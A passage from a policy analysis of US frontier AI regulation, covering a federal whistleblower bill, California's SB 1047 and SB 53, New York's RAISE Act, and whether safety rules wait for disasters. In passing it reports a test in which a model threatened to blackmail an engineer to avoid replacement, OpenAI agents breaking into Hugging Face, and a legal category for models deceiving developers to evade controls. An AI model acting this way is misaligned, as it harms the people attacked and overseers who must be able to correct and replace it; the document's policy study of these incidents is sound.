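| Ban on imposing agreements that block reports | SEC rule of 2011 | Yes | No, but such agreements could not override the Act |
| Right to refuse an unlawful order | Nuclear law, as amended in 1992 | Yes, under general state law | No |
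| Cash awards | Dodd-Frank | No | No |

Awards would be hard to add for reports of lawful dangers, because the government would have no penalty to share.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's reference to a failure to respond. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's reaction was inadequate. This overstates the burden, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that such a failure occurred. But the wording does create a problem for the first person to report a danger. A company that hasn't yet had a chance to respond hasn't failed to respond, so a worker it fired for that first warning might have no claim.

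Workers could also lose their claims by missing a deadline. The six-year limit described in The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the lawsuit, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill puts that complaint under the aviation law's procedure, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress sets a longer one, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who waited four months could lose for filing late, as Vera English did.

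The bill might also fail to protect the outside evaluators whom AI companies now invite in, because someone who works for a non-profit such as METR is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect workers whose visas depend on their employer, and explicitly include equity in the remedy, because it makes up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's pay.

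Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released that month would also have protected whistleblowers, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, and it was still pending on 5 November. Support from both parties would help the sponsors if they have to reintroduce it in January. Obernolte co-sponsors the House version, and 22 groups have endorsed the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

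### The warnings of 2026

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The bill would protect her only if her concerns involved lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger. She would then have to show that her warnings contributed to the firing, and OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

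The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July is a harder test. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. SB 53's danger provision probably would not have, since a break-in at one software company is far below its threshold. The employee might instead have been protected by showing that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. The federal bill would offer a better chance of protection if a court accepted that the danger was specific enough.

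Other insiders have left and spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over fears that AI would get out of control. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Public warnings can evidently influence legislators, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects workers who give them.

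Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed, when using them would be futile, or when serious danger is imminent. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have something similar. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights. The Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect him because no statute had prohibited the disclosure.

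### Secrecy and security

Employers have good reason to keep some information confidential. Training methods are worth billions of dollars, and a detailed report about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. A company may also struggle to distinguish a warning from a leak. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he sent its board a memo criticising the company's security. He later said that managers cited the memo as a major reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal, which press reports attributed to an alleged leak. The federal bill would protect a memo like his as a report of a security vulnerability, but the company could still dismiss someone for an unrelated leak if it had good proof.

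SB 53 partly addresses the concern that whistleblower reports could expose secrets. It exempts reports to the attorney general from public-records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. The federal bill has no such provision, and it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. The word "lawful" could leave some researchers unprotected, because federal trade-secret law gives immunity for confidentially reporting a suspected violation of law to the government, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. An employer might argue that a researcher who described a dangerous but legal training method had disclosed a trade secret unlawfully. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of danger.

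Congress could also borrow from the law for intelligence agencies, whose secrets are at least as sensitive. Since 1998, employees of these agencies have been able to take urgent concerns involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar route for AI workers would send technical details to a few officials equipped to protect them. The Grassley bill, by contrast, would protect workers who sent those details to any of the 535 members of Congress.

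## Disaster precedents in the debates over state laws

Congress has not passed any of the federal bills on frontier AI, so most of the binding rules come from the states. The most debated state bills are California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed; its successor, SB 53; and New York's RAISE Act. Supporters of all three compared AI with older dangers. Such comparisons can be used to argue for acting soon or for creating a particular institution, such as an accident board or an approval agency. Supporters may have used past disasters mostly to argue for acting soon.

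### The case for SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, more than any existing model had used. In the version that senators considered that April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out certain extreme harms, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer that couldn't rule them out needed strong security, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

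SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to review developers' certifications, write safety guidance and accredit outside auditors. The division would also have run confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, much as INPO does for reactor owners, and published anonymised incident reports, much as NASA does for pilots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes both duties but mentions neither precedent.

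The same analysis includes several comparisons by the bill's supporters. Wiener wanted to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" about letting new technology grow unchecked. He named no technology but probably meant social media. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, quoted its 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". It also cited a warning by Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could lead to a financial meltdown. Staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harm.

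In August the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a letter supporting the bill. They said AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

These comparisons are about how much harm AI could do, or how odd it is to leave it unregulated. A legislator who accepts that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war still doesn't know whether the state needs a Frontier Model Division or yearly audits. The financial comparison could have helped with that choice, because financial regulation has a well-developed system of examiners and auditors. But the Center for AI Safety used Gensler's remark only as one of several warning signs.

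The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, made the clearest argument for a particular institution. It wanted independent audits because AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". Enron's collapse would have illustrated this well, but the passage that staff quoted contains no historical example.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about threats with no basis in reality. Committee staff replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement about extinction. The signatures showed that outsiders were not the only people worried about AI, but they were weak evidence about how future models would behave. In 2024 neither side had a frontier AI accident to cite.

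OpenAI opposed the bill too. It argued that regulation belonged to the federal government and that companies would leave California, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### How the audits, the shutdown rule and the Division changed

Legislators rewrote the bill substantially between April and August 2024, and the changes mostly reduced the state's power over releases. The audits changed the most:

| Version | Who would have audited | What an audit affected |
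|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Third parties, where appropriate | Nothing directly |
| June 2024 | Auditors accredited by the Division, from 2028 | A developer needed a certificate before it could use or release a model |
| August 2024 | Any third-party auditor following state rules, every year from 2026 | A published report, with redactions |

The June version of the bill came close to approval regulation by private auditors. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff assured members that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was true in that the state would not have issued the certificates, but a developer without one would have had to keep its model off the market. The certificate requirement was gone by August, and the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still banned any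 release that posed an unreasonable risk but left that judgement to the developer.

People who publish open models worried that the shutdown rule might require them to build a switch into software that strangers would download and run. The June amendments limited the duty to training runs and models that the developer controls. The final text also required the developer to say in its protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom.

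In June the Assembly committee put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, "to supervise and direct" its work, and let the Division charge fees to cover its costs. Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July asking for changes that included dropping the Division and punishing companies mainly after harm had occurred. The August amendments removed the Division and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently. They kept a Board, now with nine members, inside the state's Government Operations Agency. Its main power was to approve or reject the agency's yearly updates to the definition of a covered model.

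Members of the Board could not have a financial interest in a company under its authority or take instructions from others. They could serve for eight years at most, and whoever appointed them, such as the governor, could have dismissed them at any time, whereas NTSB members serve fixed terms. The wording on outside influence, dismissal and the eight-year limit closely follows the rules for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, so the drafters most likely borrowed from a California law they knew.

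Other parts of the bill also came from recent sources. The 10²⁶ threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener said he had modelled the developers' duties on practices that leading AI companies had pioneered. In July 2023, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he mentioned no past disaster.

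He had three main objections:

- The bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether anyone was using a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict rules to harmless uses of large models.
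- Lawmakers had not based it on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first objection identifies a real gap. The second applies better to ordinary software than to the harms in the bill, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence, but the bill addressed events that had not happened yet, and he didn't say what evidence would be enough. He pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI.

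CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill, which it said "would have stifled AI innovation". In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which had co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a lost chance to regulate.

The veto is some evidence for the hypothesis about disasters. Newsom already agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, which was the point the comparisons supported. He rejected the bill because of how it would act, and the comparisons in the committee analyses had little bearing on that.

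### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Unlike the SB 1047 analyses, it drew policy conclusions from historical cases.

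In 1954, American tobacco companies published a newspaper advertisement saying they did not believe their products were harmful and promising to cooperate with public health officials. Their own researchers were finding evidence of harm, but the companies disputed the danger for decades. The report concluded that companies may withhold evidence about their products, so the public needs disclosure rules and independent checks.

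**Energy.** Scientists at the oil company Exxon began forecasting global warming in the late 1970s, and a 2023 study by Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that 63 to 83 percent of their forecasts were accurate. In public, the company stressed the uncertainty. The report drew a similar lesson from this case and added that delay makes a problem more expensive to fix.

The internet's early designers assumed they could trust the small number of people who would connect, and engineers have been adding security ever since. The paper concluded that early choices in both technology and policy are hard to reverse.

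The report also used nuclear weapons to answer the demand for evidence. It argued that nobody needs to see one explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. It counted modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as good evidence, along with harm that has already occurred. This answered part of Newsom's third objection. But the comparison makes AI risk look easier to predict than it is, because physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, and AI researchers can't yet calculate what a future model will do.

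The tobacco case is the most useful because it concerns what companies know and hide, which is also a problem in AI. But the paper draws only part of the lesson. The industry's secrets came out mainly through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, and the lawsuits forced companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, including review of new products before sale. The history of tobacco therefore supports liability and pre-sale approval at least as well as a duty to publish.

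### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener used the report as the basis for a second bill. Staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows members adding more of them in July 2025, such as a duty to disclose when a model passes a capability threshold. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as adopting key elements of the report. Not all of the report's recommendations reached the statute, though:

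| The report recommended | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Reports of adverse events | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Assessment by third parties | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
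| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for some employees |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year |

Mandatory audits came closest to becoming law. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement in September to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

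SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and a court could have judged whether they had done so. According to committee staff, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. It includes a finding that collective safety will partly depend on developers taking "due care", but it does not make due care a general duty.

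SB 53 requires developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, but it departs from the lesson of tobacco by not making them publish those assessments. Earlier drafts would have required publication. Under the final law, developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. State officials therefore learn things that tobacco regulators in the 1950s did not, but the companies write the summaries and outside scientists cannot check them.

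The incident rules also leave out most near misses. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already occurred. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, can apply before anyone is hurt, and then only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face probably would not have counted on the basis of the break-in alone. NASA's scheme for pilots collects the kind of early warning that these categories mostly leave out.

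Newsom criticised SB 1047 for using a computing threshold but later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, and the report had defended computing power as a reasonable first filter when combined with other measures. Still, the threshold was probably a smaller obstacle to SB 1047 in 2024 than the strength of the duties attached to it.

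By 2025, committee staff also had more evidence from AI itself. Their analysis of SB 53 described a 2022 experiment in which a drug-design system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours, and an Anthropic test in which a model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It illustrated loss of control with Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an enchanted broom floods a house because the apprentice cannot stop it fetching water. The committee may have cited few industrial disasters because it could explain the danger without them.

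### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, sponsored by Democrats Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seat belts or airbags. His comparison supports a duty to take basic precautions but doesn't settle who should check them, although car safety does have a federal agency that can order recalls.

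The bill that legislators passed was stronger than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Sponsors had already dropped an earlier requirement for yearly outside audits.

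Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to change it, and legislators enacted the changes early in 2026. They

- removed the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk;
- replaced most of the original definitions and duties with ones close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test;
- cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones;
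- kept the 72-hour deadline for incidents;
- created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers;
- moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

Hochul justified the final version by saying it built on California's law and set a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. She argued mostly for consistency between states, which would also appeal to companies that dislike rules that differ from state to state.

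The new office can write rules, assess developers and publish a yearly report. Fees from large developers will fund the office, and the attorney general can sue for most violations. No other state has given a standing office this much responsibility for frontier developers. The office is not independent in the way the NTSB is, because the head of its department answers to the governor.

The choice of department does bring in a post-crisis model, although Hochul didn't present it that way. New York created the Department of Financial Services in 2011, three years after the financial crisis, by merging its banking and insurance regulators. The department examines companies, charges them for the cost of supervision and since 2017 has required many of them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. State law directs it to foster the growth of New York's financial industry, but that duty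 does not extend to AI developers, so its conflict of interest is weaker than the federal Commerce Department's.

### Lessons cited and powers enacted

| Power | Precedent or comparison used for it | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None; Assembly staff denied that SB 1047 was a licensing scheme | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, judged first by the developer | None | None; the ban came out after passage |
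| Audit | "Grading their own homework"; tobacco and energy | Yearly outside audit | None | None |
| Incident reports | Existing reporting systems in other fields, in the California report | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Investigation | None | Lawsuits by the attorney general | State office reviews reports | Assessments by the new office; lawsuits |
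| Independent agency | None | Nine-member Board whose members could be dismissed at will | None | Office inside a state department |

The table largely supports the hypothesis for SB 1047. Supporters mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and financial collapse to describe how severe or near the danger was, while the Board, audits and shutdown rule had other sources. However, committee analyses record only some of what people said, so the evidence is incomplete. A sponsor may have described the NTSB to a colleague in private, or an advocate may have discussed drug approval at a hearing, without staff writing it down.

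SB 53 is the best evidence against the hypothesis. The California report used the tobacco and energy industries to argue for disclosure and outside checks, and a duty to disclose became the core of the statute, so these precedents did influence the choice of institution. But tobacco and climate change harm people gradually over decades, unlike sudden disasters such as Piper Alpha or the 737 MAX crashes, and concealment made both worse. Disclosure is also a weaker power than the ones that followed those sudden disasters.

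Federal proposals are further evidence that the pattern in SB 1047 does not hold for AI policy in general. Ed Markey's investigation board follows the NTSB, and Demis Hassabis's standards body follows FINRA. The pattern may be a result of timing. In 2024, Wiener was trying to persuade colleagues that a danger existed at all. By the time Markey introduced his bill in September 2026, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company.

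The choice of precedent also affected how much power the laws provided. The drug and aviation precedents suggest a veto over sales, but the California report relied most heavily on cases about hidden information, which suggest publication as the first remedy. Politics also had an effect, since legislators cut the audits, penalties and release bans while opponents pressed for a weaker law. Illinois kept its audit requirement, so the other states could probably have kept theirs. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have overridden some of these state rules.

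## Whether regulation has had to wait for a disaster

California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws before any model had caused a catastrophe as those laws define it. Many people believe that governments regulate a dangerous industry only after it has killed people. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, from autumn 2026, makes the milder claim that regulation "almost always" comes well after a technology's harms are clear. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash, and black lung, a disease of coal miners that doctors identified in the mid-19th century and the federal government did not address until 1969.

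Black lung shows that visible harm can go on for a century without leading to a federal law. In November 1968 a mine explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and Congress passed a coal safety law 13 months later. The law also limited the dust that causes black lung, although the disease had nothing to do with the explosion.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why a sudden event can lead to policy change when a slow harm cannot. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues describe his three streams of activity in *During Disaster* (2021). In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, sometimes long before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the balance between the parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. When the streams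 come together, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to get their solution adopted. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem.

Thomas Birkland thought this idea too broad to test. For Birkland, in *After Disaster*, the evidence came from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a potential focusing event, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, requires that the event

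- is sudden and fairly rare;
- does harm or reveals that harm is possible;
- affects, or could affect, a particular place or community;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland calls disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change anything. Most bring a burst of news coverage and official concern, and many lead to nothing more. DeLeo and colleagues add that a window for policy change usually opens after several similar events, and seldom after just one.

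### What voters reward

Politicians might wait for disasters because prevention wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on 3,141 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they estimated

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

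Relief means federal spending after natural disasters, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness means spending beforehand, such as flood control. Both are measured over the three years before an election, as the logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person. The county and year effects remove national swings and lasting differences between counties, so the estimates depend on changes within each county over time.

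In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief (β₂) was 0.454 and clearly different from zero. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). One extra vote was estimated to cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient on preparedness (β₃) was −0.136, which could not be distinguished from zero.

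Disaster preparedness was a better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage during the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

People who cite this study to explain why safety laws come late usually leave out its finding that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes. A safety law pays nobody directly, whether Congress passes it before or after a disaster. The study is therefore good evidence that voters undervalue prevention, but it doesn't show that they reward new regulation after a disaster.

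Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, dispute even the first point. Their national survey experiment found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the same research, says that legislators typically believe otherwise. It is easier to tell a survey that you favour flood control than to change your vote over it, so this study and the earlier one could both be right.

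Voters may care more about preventing harm from AI than from floods. In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined AI with data centres, and Landes argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local votes against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

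### The bill that was waiting in 1937

Historians have questioned the popular account of the 1938 drug law, in which Congress acted because a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Sin (2007) examine this account in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, using congressional, medical and FDA archives. They write that scholars of regulation commonly tell a "tragedy" story, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond. They warn that seeing a law follow a tragedy does not explain how the tragedy led to the law.

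In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the original bill, writes that a small group began work on it in late March 1933 and that Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June without having read all of it. Food, drug and cosmetics companies fought it for five years. Most newspapers, which depended on those companies' advertising, ignored it. The New York Times put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

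Cavers seldom doubted that Congress would pass some kind of food and drug law. The companies expected one too, and tried to make it as narrow as they could. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide that year "hastened final enactment".

The deaths also changed what was in the bill. Its drafters had kept to the existing system, in which the FDA mostly looked for violations after a product was on sale. Cavers thought a broad licensing scheme was politically impossible, and he doubted the science was ready for one. The requirement that companies file evidence of safety before selling a new drug, now the best-known part of the law, entered the bill only after the poisonings. Without them, Congress would probably still have passed a drug law, but a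 later and weaker one.

### Finishing an old bill

After a disaster, legislators tend to pass an existing draft with a new clause aimed at that disaster. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) lists earlier blocked reforms first among the factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. His list also includes the severity of the harm, clear victims and villains, how close the danger feels, a persuasive story about the cause, and repeated events.

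Congress had argued since the 1970s about a single law on who should pay for oil spills. One main obstacle was that the House wanted federal law to override stricter state rules and the Senate did not. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. More spills followed that June off Rhode Island, Delaware and Texas. The spills ended the deadlock by strengthening the states' side, and the Oil Pollution Act, which became law in August 1990, left the states' rules in place. Congress is now having the same argument about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

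It took two scandals to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which reformed auditing. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 prompted the bills that led to it, but the stronger one faced heavy opposition in the Senate. That bill had just left committee when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. President Bush signed the law five weeks later.

*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) summarises a comparison of how regulation changed after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Similar shocks led to quite different responses in different places. Some governments reorganised agencies, and others tightened standards or demanded more disclosure. In earlier slides, Balleisen says the process often takes a decade or more, because investigators need time to establish causes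 and officials need time to write rules.

### Rules that came before the harm

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island. Balleisen and colleagues cite the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which capped sulphur pollution from power stations, as another reform that came without a crisis. But the program responded to visible damage to lakes and forests, so it is a counterexample only to the claim that regulation needs a sudden disaster.

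Recombinant DNA research is a clearer case of rules that came before any disaster. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how the work could resume. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory containment. For riskier work, the guidelines also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

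The NIH issued its guidelines before any recombinant microbe had hurt anyone. They were a condition of federal research money, not a law, and did not bind private companies. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend them and passed none, partly because scientists became less worried as experiments went well. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. Nobody can say how much harm the guidelines prevented, since the danger may have been small from the start. This method would work badly for frontier AI, because private investors pay for the largest models and the government has no grant to withdraw.

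The European Union's AI Act is the most direct counterexample to the claim that regulation has had to wait for a disaster. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament pressed for such rules, against resistance from France, Germany and Italy. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

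The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer or, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These rules also cover American developers that sell there. Lawmakers knew that simpler systems had caused harm. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. But no frontier model had caused a disaster, and a popular product launch was enough to make regulation politically possible.

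### Disasters missing from the lists

Other disasters changed little. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. Federal accident-prevention rules for chemical sites still do not list the chemical. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress made it free to freeze credit records but set no general security standard for companies. After Deepwater Horizon the House passed a drilling safety bill, but the Senate never voted on it.

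Balleisen and colleagues name mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina as crises that perhaps brought no significant regulation. Both examples are debatable, because Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency in 2006, the year after Katrina, and passed a modest gun law in 2022 after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But passing a law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

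| | Major reform | Little or no reform |
|---|---|---|
| **After a sudden disaster** | 1938 drug law; Oil Pollution Act | West explosion; Equifax breach |
| **Without one** | 1974 nuclear split; DNA guidelines; EU AI Act | Most industries in most years |

People who say that safety rules always follow deaths usually draw their examples from cases that had both a disaster and a reform, which is selection bias. A fair test would compare how often reform follows a disaster with how often it happens without one.

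Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has a disaster in 10 years out of 100, that major reform follows four of the disasters, and that legislators also pass nine major reforms in the 90 quiet years. Reform is then four times as likely after a disaster, at 40 percent against 10 percent, but nine of the 13 reforms happened without one. If the four disasters that reform followed are the famous ones, somebody who listed only famous disasters would find reform after every one. Nobody has counted the real numbers for all the industries that AI writers cite.

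Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they studied were typically followed by some change. Rules that work are also hard to notice. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may ignore preparedness partly because they cannot see the damage it prevented.

Wiener (2014), one of Balleisen's co-authors, wrote that crises sometimes spur new regulation. He thinks the shock of a crisis depends on how safe people felt before it, so an accident can cause more outrage in a safer society.

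### Near misses and the summer of 2026

Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal a danger, so a near miss could create an opportunity for reform. Most don't, because only insiders hear of them. When a DC-10's cargo door blew off over Ontario in 1972, the only result was an informal fix, until the same failure caused a crash near Paris. Three Mile Island did lead to reform, probably because the whole country followed it for days.

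Organisations seem to change more easily than laws after a near miss, because a superior can order the change. In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing it. After a second error, involving nuclear parts, was discovered in 2008, the defence secretary removed the Air Force's two top leaders, and the Air Force then put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a new command.

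The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents meets much of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, unprecedented and public within days. But it injured nobody, and its victim was a company that most voters had probably never heard of. By early December it and the year's other AI incidents had been followed by these responses:

| Type | Response |
|---|---|
| Statements | Amodei calls for slower development (12 September); House Speaker Mike Johnson says AI legislation can't be rushed (13 September); President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (14 September) |
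| Executive acts | Voluntary White House accord (29 September); voluntary federal guidance on incidents (October) |
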